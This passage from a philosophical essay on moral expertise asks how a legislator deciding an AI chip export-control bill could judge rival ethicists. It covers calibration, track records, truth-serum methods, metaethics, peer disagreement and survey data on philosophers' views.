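Pierson raised a related worry with McGrath. If someone's moral judgement is unreliable, the people who seem wise to them will be unreliable too, because those are the people who agree with them.

Suppose an adviser answers yes-or-no moral questions correctly with probability a, a client answers them correctly with probability c, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so:

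Rate of agreement = ac + (1 − a)(1 − c)

If the client is right 40% of the time and the adviser 80% of the time, they agree on 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 44% of questions. A second adviser who flips a coin agrees with the client 50% of the time. A client who chooses advisers by how often they agree with the client will therefore prefer the one who flips a coin.

| | Client right 40% of the time | Client right 50% | Client right 60% | Client right 90% |
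|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Adviser right 20%** | 56% | 50% | 44% | 26% |
| **Adviser right 50%** | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| **Adviser right 80%** | 44% | 50% | 56% | 74% |

Better advisers agree with the client more often only if the client is right more than half the time. A client who knew that she was right only 40% of the time could look for the adviser who disagreed with her most. But she can't know how often she is right without a way to check moral judgements, which is missing.

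Agreement is weak evidence of an adviser's quality, even for a client who is right 60% of the time. Over 50 questions, she should expect to agree with the good adviser 28 times and with the coin-flipper 25 times, and the coin-flipper has about a one in four chance of agreeing with her at least 28 times.

Their mistakes are also unlikely to be independent. People who grew up in the same place, read the same books and belong to the same party tend to make the same mistakes. An adviser who shared all of this client's prejudices would agree with her 100% of the time and still be right only 60% of the time. She would find him far more impressive than the expert who is right 80% of the time. This seems to me the more serious danger for a legislator, since her judgement is probably better than chance but her advisers are likely to be much like her.

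### Checking intuitions like instruments

Philosophers have a version of this problem with their own methods. They often test moral principles against intuitions, which are judgements about particular cases that seem right without argument. For example, most people feel it would be wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. When a principle and an intuition conflict, philosophers revise one or the other until their principles and intuitions are consistent, a process they call reflective equilibrium.

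In *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, Cummins (1998) observed that scientists do much the same when they adjust a theory to fit their observations and dismiss some observations as errors. But scientists can test their instruments. Critics asked whether the mountains Galileo saw on the moon were flaws in his telescope. Cummins thought the proper reply was to point the telescope at something whose size and shape they already knew.

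Cummins argued that intuition is useless because "it can be calibrated only when it is not needed". Irikefe sets out Cummins's reasoning in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*. Cummins thought a proper test would check intuitions against answers that came from something else. Experts' intuitions couldn't supply those answers, because nobody has calibrated them either, and the test couldn't consist of cases on which everyone already agrees. Only a fully worked-out theory of the subject could supply them, and anyone who had one could use it to answer every question directly.

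Irikefe objects that eyesight would fail this test too. An ophthalmologist has to look at the chart to check a patient's vision, and if a colleague has checked the ophthalmologist's eyes, someone must have checked the colleague's. We could test sight against touch, but then we would be relying on touch without having tested it. Since sight is obviously a source of knowledge, Cummins must be asking for too much.

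That seems right, but errors of sight are still easier to correct than errors of moral judgement. Someone who misjudges a doorway will walk into the frame, whereas the only risk in misjudging a philosopher's example, as Avner Baz remarks, is "bumping your head against the philosophical consensus". Irikefe doubts that contact with reality corrects people so reliably. He cites a survey that showed almost 700 American adults photographs of the crowds at Donald Trump's and Barack Obama's inaugurations. In it, 15% of Trump's voters said that the half-empty picture showed more people, compared with 3% of non-voters. But most of his voters didn't say so, and anyone willing to count heads could have settled the matter, while two ethicists who disagree about the bill have nothing similar to count.

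### Easy cases as seed questions

Weinberg, Crowley and colleagues (2012) point out in *Intuition & Calibration* that if we know an instrument is accurate over part of its range, and understand it well enough to expect the same accuracy elsewhere, we can extrapolate. For ethicists, easy moral questions could be the part of the range we check. The legislator could ask each ethicist whether it is wrong to torture a baby for fun, or to mark down a student for having a foreign name, and use these as Cooke uses seed questions. The legislator would be right about nearly all of them herself, so an ethicist's agreement with her would be a good measure of the ethicist's accuracy on them.

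Irikefe defends this sort of extrapolation. He thinks people judge philosophers' examples with the same abilities they use every day to tell whether someone has been cruel or kind, much as ordinary chess players can handle a position they have never seen because the board and pieces are the same. He would restrict the method to realistic cases, meaning ones that could easily happen in the world as it is now, even if they rarely do. These include winning the lottery but not splitting into two people. He also thinks experiments should settle whether people judge a particular case reliably.

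There is some evidence that people's judgements about sacrificial dilemmas are connected to their judgements about ordinary misconduct. Irikefe describes a 2015 study by Guy Kahane and colleagues, who gave people four dilemmas like the footbridge and also asked them about misconduct such as an underpaid executive padding his expenses by about $3,000. People who approved of sacrificing one person to save several also tended to be more lenient about the misconduct. The correlation was only 0.25, which accounts for about 6% of the variation, so one kind of answer poorly predicts the other.

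A bigger problem is that all serious candidates would pass. If both of the legislator's ethicists answer all fifty easy questions correctly, she learns that neither has abhorrent moral views, which she probably assumed, but not which of them to believe about the bill. Easy cases also tend to be easy because every consideration points the same way. Nobody has to decide how many lives fairness is worth to see that torturing a baby is wrong. An ethicist could answer every such question correctly and still weigh fairness and safety badly when they conflict, as they do here.

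So this test measures truth only in cases where the legislator needs no help. Weinberg and colleagues concluded that there was not yet a good way to calibrate philosophical intuitions, although they thought one might emerge.

### Being ahead of one's time

Questions that used to divide people and no longer do would make a harder test. Living ethicists already know the accepted answers, so there is no point in asking them, but the legislator can look at who gave those answers early. The utilitarian Jeremy Bentham argued in the eighteenth century that the suffering of animals matters, and John Stuart Mill, also a utilitarian, argued for the equality of women in the nineteenth. Pierson and Gibert asked McGrath whether such a record is evidence that utilitarians are moral experts. McGrath said that it did seem to count in favour of utilitarianism, though it would have to be compared with the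 records of Kantians and others.

Pierson noted that utilitarians now use the same record to argue that the rest of us are neglecting future people. This could matter a great deal to AI policy, because the interests of future people, if counted, can outweigh almost every other consideration in a decision about superintelligence.

The main strength of this evidence is that it resembles a successful forecast. A theory that led someone to condemn a practice when nearly everybody accepted it has passed a harder test than one philosophers adjusted afterwards to fit. But a fair record must include the misses. Mill also thought despotism was a legitimate way to govern "barbarians", and he spent most of his career at the East India Company. Other traditions also have hits. A group of Quakers in Pennsylvania protested against slavery in 1688, sixty years before Bentham was born, so by this method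 their theology deserves credit too.

Luck may also explain some impressive records. Suppose a thousand thinkers each held five unpopular moral views, and each view had a one in ten chance of becoming generally accepted. About nine of them would be ahead of their time on at least three views by chance alone, and we would remember those nine.

It is also unclear what the successful reformers had in common. Bentham reasoned from an abstract principle about suffering. But McGrath thinks American opinion about same-sex couples changed so quickly in the 1990s largely because people saw that public figures they already loved were gay.

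Finally, we judge these thinkers by our own moral views, so their record measures how early they agreed with us. It is evidence that they were right only to the extent that we are. This is hardly a worry about slavery, where we have every reason to think we are right.

### Coming round to the other person's view

The legislator could also keep a more personal record. McGrath suggests that if I have often disagreed with you and usually come round to your view after more reflection or experience, I may reasonably think you are more likely to be right where we still disagree. David Enoch, a philosopher who defends moral deference, gives an example in which he tends to think his country's latest war is justified and later changes his mind, while a friend sees the problem from the start.

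This method avoids a limitation of counting agreements. If I mark you down every time you disagree with me, I can never conclude that your judgement is better than mine. Nguyen gives the example of an academic adviser who keeps challenging his student's considered views. The student usually finds the adviser's arguments better and comes to see his own earlier opinions as naive. The student is still using his own judgement, but he has a reason to rate the adviser's above it.

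The method's weakness is that a persuasive person can produce the same record as a wise one. Recruits to a cult come to agree with the leader on nearly everything, and they also look back on their old opinions as naive. So the legislator should ask what changed her mind. Suppose that she and the ethicist have disagreed ten times, and that she has since come to agree with him on seven. If she did so each time after a long dinner with him, this may show only that she likes him. Her record would be better evidence of his judgement if she changed her mind on her own, say after visiting the firms that a law had shut out, and if he rarely changed his mind to agree with her.

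She should also check whether he reached the right view before her because he had better moral judgement or because he knew the facts better. Enoch's friend may oppose wars sooner because he is better at predicting how many people they will kill. That would be a good reason to trust his forecasts, which she could test in the ordinary way, but not a reason to trust his moral judgement.

The method directly measures agreement between the adviser and her later self. It measures truth only if her moral judgement has improved in the meantime. Most people believe their moral judgement improves with age, and they may be right, but they have no independent check on that either.

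### Evidence from outside ethics

Outsiders can calibrate particle physics indirectly, trusting it because reactors work. To do the same for ethics, they would need a field with visible results that relied on ethics, and Nguyen can think of none. The philosopher Dien Ho is more optimistic about moral experts. He argues that disagreement about moral theory shouldn't rule them out, since nobody concludes from the incompatibility of quantum mechanics and general relativity that there are no experts on physics. Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, replies that physicists can disagree about theory and still be experts because their theories make the same successful predictions. In ethics, the judgements that would serve as observations are often themselves in dispute, and people consult a moral expert partly to learn which judgements they ought to make.

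Hospitals seem the most promising place to look for visible results, since their ethicists regularly advise on real cases. *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics* argues that these ethicists can be specialised experts who give substantive moral advice, but that a central obstacle is building feedback mechanisms to assess how good they are. A hospital could ask families six months after a decision whether they regretted it. The answers would be useful, but they would measure satisfaction, and an ethicist who told families what they wanted to hear might score very well.

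Ethics has links to logic and to the factual sciences, so outsiders can catch an ethicist who contradicts himself or gets the law wrong. The legislator could use such checks to recognise a weak moral expert, meaning someone who works out the implications and trade-offs of moral views. They may even help her find a stronger kind. *Beyond All‐or‐Nothing Approaches to Moral Expertise* argues that, all things being equal, people who understand moral problems better must also be better judges of them. If so, a test of understanding is indirectly a test of judgement. But other things may not be equal, because someone who knows every argument about export controls also knows which ones to use to defend what he already believed.

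McGrath suggests unrest as another outside sign. Many people think that a society will go worse if it does more that is wrong, and if so, unrest is some evidence of injustice. Anyone can see a riot without settling a moral question, but interpreting it takes moral judgement. In 1962 people rioted at the University of Mississippi because it was about to admit a Black student, and two people died. The university's earlier refusal to admit Black students was much less just but had led to much less unrest. A sufficiently brutal government may have hardly any unrest.

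The people with the best grounds for complaint about the bill may be abroad, where nothing they do will disturb Washington. Unrest mainly measures how many people are angry and able to act on their anger. A legislator can use it to decide where to look for an injustice, but she still has to judge whether the anger is justified.

### Scoring ethicists on opinion

Although the legislator can't score ethicists on what is right, she could score them on what people will think is right. Gallup found that 27% of Americans wanted the law to recognise same-sex marriages in 1996, and around 70% did by the early 2020s. An ethicist who forecast that rise in 1996 would have earned an excellent Brier score. The Forecasting Research Institute did something similar when it asked members of its panel on AI to predict the panel's later views.

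A test of how well people predict changes in moral opinion measures foresight. If moral opinion generally improves as people learn more and argue with each other, people who can predict where it is going can indirectly tell what is right. But opinion sometimes gets worse, and a German who correctly predicted in 1925 that his neighbours would become much more hostile to Jews would also have scored well. A pollster with no moral views might score higher than every ethicist.

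A better version would ask the ethicists to predict what a random group of citizens will think of the bill after a weekend of hearing from both sides. The legislator could then hold the weekend and compare the predictions with the citizens' opinions, all within a month. This would at least exclude some changes of opinion that come from propaganda or ignorance. She would still be measuring how well the ethicists predict opinions, but those opinions would deserve more respect.

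Another family of methods needs no later event. In 2004 Dražen Prelec, a behavioural scientist at MIT, proposed one that he called a Bayesian truth serum. Each person answers a question and also predicts how everyone else will answer. People score higher if their answer is more common than the group predicted. Those who sincerely hold an opinion tend to think it more common than other people do, so they expect the group to underestimate how common it is. Under certain assumptions, their best strategy is to answer honestly.

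Prelec and two colleagues later used the same idea to find correct answers that most people miss. Suppose we ask 100 people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Sixty say yes and expect 90% of the group to agree with them. The other 40 know that the capital is Harrisburg, but they know this is a common mistake, so they expect 80% to say yes. On average, the group predicts that only 14% will say no. Since 40% actually do, "no" is surprisingly popular, and it is correct. The method works because people who know the answer also know that many others will get it wrong.

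On moral questions, choosing the answer that is more popular than people expect can select a prejudice as well as a correct view. Early abolitionists knew what most people thought about slavery, and more people may have privately agreed with them than anyone guessed. But if 40% of a town secretly despises its immigrants, and each of them thinks that hardly anyone else does, the method will select their prejudice. It finds the right answer about Pennsylvania's capital because the capital's location influences what people believe. Part of what we wanted to find out is whether moral truth influences moral belief in a similar way.

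The legislator could still use the original truth serum for its intended purpose, rewarding honesty. Gibert pointed out to McGrath that philosophers have professional incentives to defend new views, so they may not believe what they publish.

There is a mathematical reason to expect that agreement among ethicists will not be enough to measure their accuracy, however we analyse it. Suppose three ethicists answer many yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes are independent. The first and second agree 62% of the time, the first and third 56%, and the second and third 54%. We would see these figures if the three were right 80%, 70% and 60% of the time, but also if they were right 20%, 30% and 40% of the time. We can narrow their accuracy to these two possibilities without knowing a single correct answer, but to choose between them we have to assume that the group as a whole is right more often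 than not.

### Whether metaethics makes a difference

The problem is worst for moral realists who think moral facts don't depend on what anyone believes, because on their view everyone could agree and still be wrong. Other theories of what morality is might seem to remove the problem.

Cultural relativism, in its simplest form, does provide an independent check on moral judgement. If "the bill is unfair" means that the bill breaks our society's accepted moral code, a good survey can test the claim, and the legislator can calibrate her ethicist as she would a pollster. But on this view Bentham was wrong about animals when he wrote, and his claims became true only when enough people agreed with him. A more careful relativist could say that a society's standards include commitments that its members haven't thought through. Perhaps the British already objected to cruelty in a way that covered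 animals, and Bentham merely pointed this out. That is more plausible, but a survey is no longer enough, because someone has to judge what the standards imply. The legislator also has to decide whether to use the standards of Washington or those of the people in Kuala Lumpur who will go without the chips.

If moral truth instead depends on each person's own values, the legislator's record of coming round to the ethicist's views becomes much better evidence of his reliability. Suppose the right answer for her is whatever she would accept after full reflection. Her later, more considered opinions are then evidence of what that answer is. She would still have to rule out the possibility that he had charmed her or worn her down.

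On an expressivist account, moral judgements are something like plans, so when the legislator calls the ethicist reliable, she is partly endorsing his way of forming plans. Rating a moral adviser is then partly a moral judgement, which explains why there is no neutral check. This doesn't help her choose an adviser, however. She could test whether his plans are consistent and whether they match the ones she would endorse on reflection, but it may not be clear to an expressivist what further calibration could mean.

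Constructivism offers the most hope of a real check because it uses a procedure whose steps other people can follow, just as a student can often follow a proof they could never have discovered. Gibert gave McGrath an example that takes no special moral talent to follow. Someone wants to break promises whenever it suits him. If everyone acted on that principle, promises would be worthless and he couldn't make any, so the principle fails.

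The procedure is harder to apply to the bill, because the result depends on how one describes the principle behind it. "Keep dangerous tools away from people who can't secure them" seems like a principle everyone could act on, while "Keep the best tools for our own companies" seems much less like one. The legislator has to decide which description is accurate and which features of the bill belong in it, and that takes the kind of judgement she was hoping to test.

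Constructivists also disagree about how widely moral answers apply. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* contrasts relativist versions, on which the answers vary with each person's commitments, with Korsgaard's, on which some commitments come with being an agent. On her view some answers hold for everybody, so the apparent oddness of moral deference is as puzzling for her as it is for realists. David Velleman's position is in between. He thinks all agents want to understand themselves, which gives them a few general moral themes in common but leaves room for a lot of variation. These themes are probably too general to settle a rule about who may buy advanced chips.

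The legislator would need a reason to think one of these theories was true before relying on it, even if it would make her ethicist the easiest to test. But philosophers disagree about metaethics, and there is no independent way to check their answers either.

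## What follows when moral experts disagree

Suppose the legislator consults two ethicists, a critic and a defender of the bill, who disagree about whether it is unjust to the people it shuts out. They have similar training and have read the same papers. The legislator has no settled view and cannot check either man's record. Their disagreement leaves her unsure whom to believe, and it may also give each of them reason to doubt himself.

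### McGrath's argument

In *Moral Disagreement and Moral Expertise* (2008), McGrath argued that people know much less about morality than they think, because they disagree so much. She used the word "controversial" in a special sense. A belief of yours is controversial if someone else denies it and you have no more reason to think that this person is mistaken than that you are. Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, sets out the argument in two steps:

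1. Our beliefs about hotly contested moral questions are controversial in this sense.
2. Controversial beliefs do not amount to knowledge.

Therefore, our beliefs about hotly contested moral questions do not amount to knowledge.

McGrath's examples of contested questions include the death penalty, abortion, eating meat and how much to give to people in dire need. The justice of a capability restriction is surely contested too.

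She supported the second premise with an everyday case. You think a train leaves at a quarter past the hour, and your friend Alice thinks it leaves at half past. If you know that Alice used an old timetable, you can keep your belief. But if, as far as you can tell, you are both equally likely to have made the mistake, you don't know when the train leaves, even if you happen to be right. Cosker-Rowland (2019), in *Companions in Guilt Arguments in the Epistemology of Moral Disagreement*, adds that your reason for suspecting Alice has to be independent of the disagreement. You can't dismiss her belief just because you remember reading "quarter past", since she presumably remembers reading "half past".

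As for the first premise, McGrath thought that when similar people in similar circumstances disagree widely about whether something has a property, they are probably not well equipped to detect it. In other fields, people can know something despite disagreement if nearly everyone agrees with them, as with the existence of an external world, or if the experts do, as with human evolution, which many people deny. Contested moral questions have no consensus, and without an independent check, nobody can show that the experts agree with them.

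### Moving towards the other view, or holding firm

Philosophers who accept something like the second premise are called conciliationists. They think that if you disagree with someone you have good reason to consider an epistemic peer, you should move towards that person's view. An epistemic peer is someone about as likely as you are to be right on the matter in dispute. Opponents of conciliationism think you may often keep your view unchanged.

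Suppose the critic is 90% sure that the bill is unjust, the defender is 90% sure that it is just, and each regards the other as a peer. A conciliationist would tell them both to drop to about 50%. Someone who favours holding firm could say that the critic may stay at 90% if he has weighed the arguments correctly, and that the defender should then never have been so confident. Smyth (2019), in *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*, describes a moderate version of this view, on which you can safely ignore evidence about your reliability when you have a lot of direct evidence for your belief.

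Adam Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) contains an argument against holding firm. If the critic remains 70% sure that he is right whenever the two ethicists disagree, then after a hundred disagreements he should expect to have been right in about 70. He would then conclude that he is the better ethicist without having checked any answers. Elga thinks this is absurd, and that seems right. The critic could reasonably stay about 70% sure if he already had reason to think himself better. For instance, if he gets 90% of yes-or-no questions right, the defender gets 80% right, and their mistakes are independent, then the critic alone is right on 18% of all questions and the defender alone on 8%. The critic is therefore right in 18 of every 26 disagreements, or about 69%.

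As Weatherson points out, conciliationism is itself a philosophical position. Able philosophers reject it, so anyone who follows it seems to have a reason to stop believing it.

The legislator doesn't need to wait for philosophers to settle this. Only someone who has weighed the arguments and reached a view can hold firm, and she has done neither. The critic may be justified in his 90% confidence, but she could find that out only by weighing his arguments herself, and then she would be taking his advice rather than deferring to him.

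### Too little common ground

Elga is a conciliationist, but he doesn't think people have to give up their views on everything contested. To decide whether someone is your peer on a question, you set aside your own reasoning about it and ask how likely the other person is to get it right. This is easy with a multiplication problem, because you can go by how well your friend usually multiplies, but it is much harder with abortion. Elga imagines two friends, Ann and Beth, at opposite ends of the political spectrum. They have also discussed whether people have souls, whether doctors may ever stop treating a dying baby, and how much rights matter in ethics, and Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of this. So even when Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she expects Beth to get that wrong too.

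This challenges the first premise, since Ann does have more reason to suspect Beth of error than to suspect herself. But Beth can reason in the same way about Ann, and this reasoning leads at least one of them further astray. Cosker-Rowland (2017), in *The epistemology of moral disagreement*, also doubts that such cases are typical. People who disagree about abortion still agree that slavery and torturing the innocent for fun are wrong. And we often disagree about, say, the moral status of animals with friends who share nearly all our other moral views and whose judgement we respect. It would be strange not to count them as peers.

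Vavova (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism*, argues by contrast that a disagreement should move you only if you have good reason to think the other person is as likely to be right as you are, and that you lack such a reason when the two of you share no common ground. If a friend disagrees with you only about abortion, you can judge her moral reliability by the moral beliefs you share. But if a homicidal sociopath disagrees with you about every moral question, setting aside everything in dispute leaves you nothing to judge her by. You have no independent reason to think she is less likely to be right than you are, but you also have no reason to think she is equally likely to be right. If you had to give way whenever you couldn't independently show that you were more reliable, then meeting someone who disagreed with you about everything would oblige you to give up all your beliefs,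 including that snow is white.

If this is right, the second premise is too strong as McGrath states it. Your belief that murder is wrong would count as controversial because of the sociopath, but you may surely keep it. However, Vavova doesn't defend confident opinions about hard cases, such as whether torture or the death penalty is ever justified. She thinks the evidence on these questions is unclear and people's interests distort their judgement, so a modest person would be unsure even before hearing that anyone disagreed.

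Neither reply helps the legislator much. Ann can discount Beth only because she already has views about souls and rights. If the legislator has firm views on related questions, such as whether drug companies should share vaccine patents with poor countries, she could favour whichever ethicist agrees with them. But as we saw with advisers and clients, agreement with her counts in an ethicist's favour only if she is right more often than not. If she has no such views, her position is like a case Vavova describes, in which you know that two people have radically different worldviews but not what those worldviews are. Vavova says you should have no confidence that they are equally likely to be right about anything, so the legislator couldn't even put the odds at 50-50.

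### Advantages that one side may have

McGrath's first premise has startling consequences if it means that everyone is everyone else's peer on moral questions. Sherman tentatively thinks there is nothing inherently wrong with human cloning, but in a 2014 Gallup poll, a large majority of Americans said it was wrong. If he had to count each of them as a peer, he would have to become highly confident of a view he now rejects. Killoren (2010), in *Moral intuitions, reliability and disagreement*, raised the possibility that the dead count too, and suggested that most of our peers and superiors throughout history may have found slavery permissible.

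King (2011), in *McGrath on Moral Knowledge*, argues that the premise is poorly supported and probably false. His example, which Sherman quotes, is the abolitionists, who had good reason to think that money from the slave trade was distorting their opponents' moral judgement. McGrath accepted this. Nobody has an independent check showing that money makes moral judgement less accurate, but it distorts judgement about so many other things that morality would be a surprising exception. She then asked whether there was any controversy today in which one side clearly depended on bad arguments, false information or obvious bias.

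Sherman thinks you may stop treating your opponents as peers if their beliefs are dogmatic, favour the status quo and come from biases such as prejudice or misread statistics, while yours are not like this. His two examples are same-sex marriage and the equality of women. Cosker-Rowland finds the argument incomplete. Many people who support women's equality are also dogmatic about it. Fitting the status quo can't count against a belief either, because egoists could then claim an advantage for being unconventional. That leaves bias, and Sherman would need more evidence that only one side is biased.

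Even so, an outsider can use this reply, because she can look for bias and false information without having a view about justice. The legislator can ask who pays each ethicist, as she might with her misuse advisers, and have someone check the factual claims they rely on. In this dispute, however, she may well find problems on both sides. Large companies would gain from the bill and small ones would lose, so both have a motive to fund a sympathetic philosopher. If neither ethicist has taken any money, she still does not know which one to trust.

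### Whether the argument proves too much

Jason Decker and Daniel Groll argued in 2013 that McGrath's standards would rule out a lot of knowledge that has nothing to do with morality. Some Christians believe the earth is less than 10,000 years old, deny that evolutionary biologists are the experts on its age, and trust their pastors instead. The fossil record is the obvious independent check, but some of the pastors say God planted the fossils. By McGrath's standards, it seems that not even a biologist knows that the earth is millions of years old. Since biologists plainly do know this, Decker and Groll conclude that her standards are wrong. They object to the second premise and to her account of how experts' agreement can protect a belief.

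In the 2019 chapter, Cosker-Rowland tries to save the argument with an extra rule. If two theories are otherwise equally good, we should prefer the one that requires fewer kinds of things to exist. This is how we justify not believing in unicorns. The rule also favors an old earth with ordinary fossils over the theory that the fossils were planted, because that theory requires a supernatural being to plant them. McGrath can appeal to this rule because nearly everyone who has thought about it accepts it, including religious thinkers such as Aquinas. The repair seems reasonable, but it won't help anyone choose between the critic and the defender, because neither believes in any entity that the other doesn't.

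Decker and Groll's other example comes from mathematics. In 1990 a reader of *Parade* magazine sent the columnist Marilyn vos Savant a puzzle about a game show. A car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. You pick a door. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers to let you switch. Vos Savant said you should, because your first choice is right only one time in three and switching wins the other two times. Professors and people with doctorates in mathematics wrote in to say she was wrong. The controversy died down only after schools ran about 1,000 experiments, which showed she was right. Decker and Groll think she obviously knew the answer before then, despite the disagreement.

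Cosker-Rowland agrees and tries to explain why. Marilyn vos Savant's critics in the Monty Hall dispute hadn't answered her argument, only repeated that the remaining doors must have equal chances. She could also explain why they had gone wrong, since the correct answer is so counterintuitive, and nobody could explain equally well how she might have gone wrong. An ethicist could in principle be in the same position, but Cosker-Rowland concedes that this may never happen. Two people who contradict each other about justice may both have reasoned as reliably as anyone can, whereas if they contradict each other about a sum, at least one of them has probably made a mistake.

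The story is discouraging for outsiders, because someone in 1990 who couldn't follow the argument and sided with the answer that had more doctorates behind it could easily have been wrong. Vos Savant may have known all along that she was right, but many of her readers needed the experiments to be convinced, and no one can run an experiment to find out whether the bill is just.

### Experts whom outsiders cannot use

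The arguments so far concern what people may believe when others disagree with them. Cross (2015), in *Moral Philosophy, Moral Expertise, and the Argument from Disagreement*, instead argues that when moral philosophers with roughly equal credentials disagree about a practical issue, people who aren't philosophers have no good reason to defer to them. This version of the argument doesn't need McGrath's second premise, because it applies even if some of the philosophers know the answer. According to Cosker-Rowland, Cross concludes that moral philosophers should not serve as experts on ethics committees and policy panels, as they now do in some countries. Archard (2011), in *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, is also sceptical of philosophers' expertise, but he rejects the argument from disagreement.

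Cosker-Rowland argues that disagreement could instead be a good reason to put some philosophers on the panel. Even if disagreement undermines most people's opinions about euthanasia or cloning, it may not undermine the opinion of a philosopher at the "cutting edge" of the debate, who knows every argument anyone has made and has published a new one that nobody has been able to answer. Such philosophers might be the only people with justified beliefs about the issue.

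The philosophers at the cutting edge of a debate, whose arguments their opponents have failed to answer, could help a legislator if she could tell who they were. She could ask a critic and a defender of a policy to reply in writing to each other's best argument, and notice if one of them ignored it, but she would often have to judge for herself whether a reply was any good. It also takes time to find out that an argument has no answer. The US government first used export controls on a specific AI model in June 2026, so a philosopher's argument about such controls may be unanswered only because others have had little time to reply. Two philosophers could also both be at the cutting edge, each with an argument that the other has failed to answer.

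### Three conclusions that are easy to confuse

People have used moral disagreement to support at least three claims: that there are no moral truths, that nobody knows the answers to contested moral questions, and that non-experts can't use what moral experts tell them.

J. L. Mackie argued that there are no objective moral truths. He thought that people's different ways of life explain the variation in moral codes better than the idea that most people have a distorted view of objective values. Brian Leiter, following Nietzsche, applies this reasoning to experts. Moral philosophers have argued for centuries without agreeing on the foundations of their subject, and he thinks the best explanation is that there are no objective moral facts. In *Moral realism and expert disagreement*, Singh replies that philosophers also disagree about whether such facts exist, so if expert disagreement counted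 against the view that they do, it would count equally against the view that they don't.

Moral disagreement also has less dramatic explanations. Moral questions are complicated, and people tend to believe what suits them. McGrath herself thinks that disagreement is weak evidence against moral truth. But as Smyth points out, realists who blame disagreement on bias have to explain why their own beliefs aren't biased too. If they can't, they can still believe that there are moral truths, but they have reason to doubt that they know them.

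That doubt is no reason to question whether there is a moral truth. Vavova compares it to our ignorance of how the universe began. If we had no evidence about that, we should have no opinion, but the universe would still have begun in some particular way. McGrath's 2008 conclusion also applies only to contested questions, and she has since become fairly optimistic about moral knowledge in general. Phillips (2020), reviewing her book *Moral Knowledge*, reports McGrath's working hypothesis that people can get moral knowledge in any of the ways they get ordinary empirical knowledge.

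Outsiders may be unable to use moral experts even if there are moral truths and some of the experts know them. Suppose two ethicists judge whether each of many proposed laws is just, and each question has a correct answer. One ethicist is right 95% of the time and the other 55%, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the better ethicist is right about 94% of the time. He may well know the answer, and on the steadfast view he can go on knowing it after hearing his colleague. But a legislator who can't tell which of them is better has to pick one at random when they disagree, and she will be right half the time.

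Conversely, an adviser can be worth listening to without knowing the answer. Lackey imagines a doctor so modest that she doesn't believe her own diagnoses, and therefore doesn't know them, although they are nearly always correct. Her patients should still listen to her. Even slight reliability can help someone who has to act. Killoren gives the example of a coin that lands heads 50.1% of the time. You wouldn't be justified in believing that the next toss will be heads, but if you had to bet, you should bet on heads. The legislator has to vote, so McGrath's conclusion that nobody knows the answer wouldn't by itself make the ethicists useless to her. She would gain something from following one of them if she had any reason to think him even slightly more likely to be right.

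### The critic and the defender

She should begin with the same-facts test, since many apparent moral disagreements are really about facts, as Vavova notes. If the critic objects only because he expects small firms to lose access for ten years rather than two, someone who knows about licensing could settle the dispute.

Suppose instead that they agree on all the facts. The critic thinks a government that blocks a sale harms the buyer, and the defender thinks it merely fails to help. They agree about most other moral questions and respect each other's work, so Elga's reason for discounting an opponent doesn't apply. Conciliationists would tell both of them to become much less sure. If they hold firm, the legislator will hear two confident verdicts, but she can't tell from their confidence who is right. If she also finds no difference in their funding, their grasp of the facts or their replies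 to each other, she has no reason to defer to either man.

The critic and the defender can still tell the legislator a good deal. Goldman distinguishes the main questions in a field from secondary questions about the arguments and evidence. Lackey observes that people who disagree completely about whether abortion is wrong mostly agree on which issues matter, such as whether a fetus is a person. Similarly, the critic and the defender could both tell the legislator that the bill's justice depends largely on whether blocking a sale counts as harming someone. Lackey thinks the problem of rival experts is intractable if an expert's word is supposed to replace the listener's own reasons, and she proposes treating experts as advisers instead. The legislator can learn from two advisers who disagree, because she can consider both sets of reasons.

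She shouldn't treat the split as support for a compromise. If she is 50% confident that the bill is unjust, it doesn't follow that the bill is half unjust, or that it would become just if it let in half of the excluded firms. The critic might say that the compromise still wrongs the other half, and the defender might say that it lets in enough people to make an attack likely.

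## How far ethicists agree, and what their agreement would show

Two ethicists who disagree about the bill may not be typical of their profession. If nineteen of twenty ethicists sided with the critic, the legislator might reasonably treat the defender as an outlier, much as she would treat a lone doctor who rejected a standard treatment. Nobody seems to have surveyed a large sample of ethicists about capability restrictions, but good surveys exist on other moral questions, and ethicists agree on some of those questions more than their reputation suggests.

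### What philosophers think

Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report the largest of these surveys. In autumn 2020 they invited 7,685 philosophers to take part, and 1,785 (23%) finished. Each answered at least 50 of the 100 questions and could accept or lean towards more than one answer to a question. More than half worked in the US, and 80% placed themselves in the analytic tradition, which dominates English-speaking philosophy.

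The ethicists split three ways on moral theory. About 32% favoured deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results, 31% favoured consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, and 37% favoured virtue ethics, which starts from what a person of good character would do. But 62% were moral realists, who think there are moral facts that could make a theory right or wrong.

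They agreed much more about some practical questions.

| Question | Most popular answer | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|
| **Abortion in the first three months** | Permissible: 82% | Impermissible: 13% |
| **Capital punishment** | Impermissible: 75% | Permissible: 18% |
| **Genetic engineering of humans** | Permissible: 64% | Impermissible: 20% |
| **Turning a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five** | Turn it: 63% | Don't: 13% |
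| **Pushing a man off a footbridge to save five** | Don't push: 56% | Push: 22% |
| **Eating meat in ordinary circumstances** | Permissible: 48% | Impermissible: 45% |

Opinion was more divided on the political theories relevant to the bill. Egalitarianism had 44% support, communitarianism 27% and libertarianism 13%.

Among specialists in normative ethics, 49% thought eating meat was wrong, close to the 45% of all the philosophers surveyed. Bourget and Chalmers mention an earlier survey by Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues that found a larger gap, with 60% of ethicists and 45% of other philosophers rating eating meat as morally bad. Even that gap is hard to interpret, because studying ethics may lead people to see what is wrong with eating meat, or people who already worry about animals may be more likely to study ethics.

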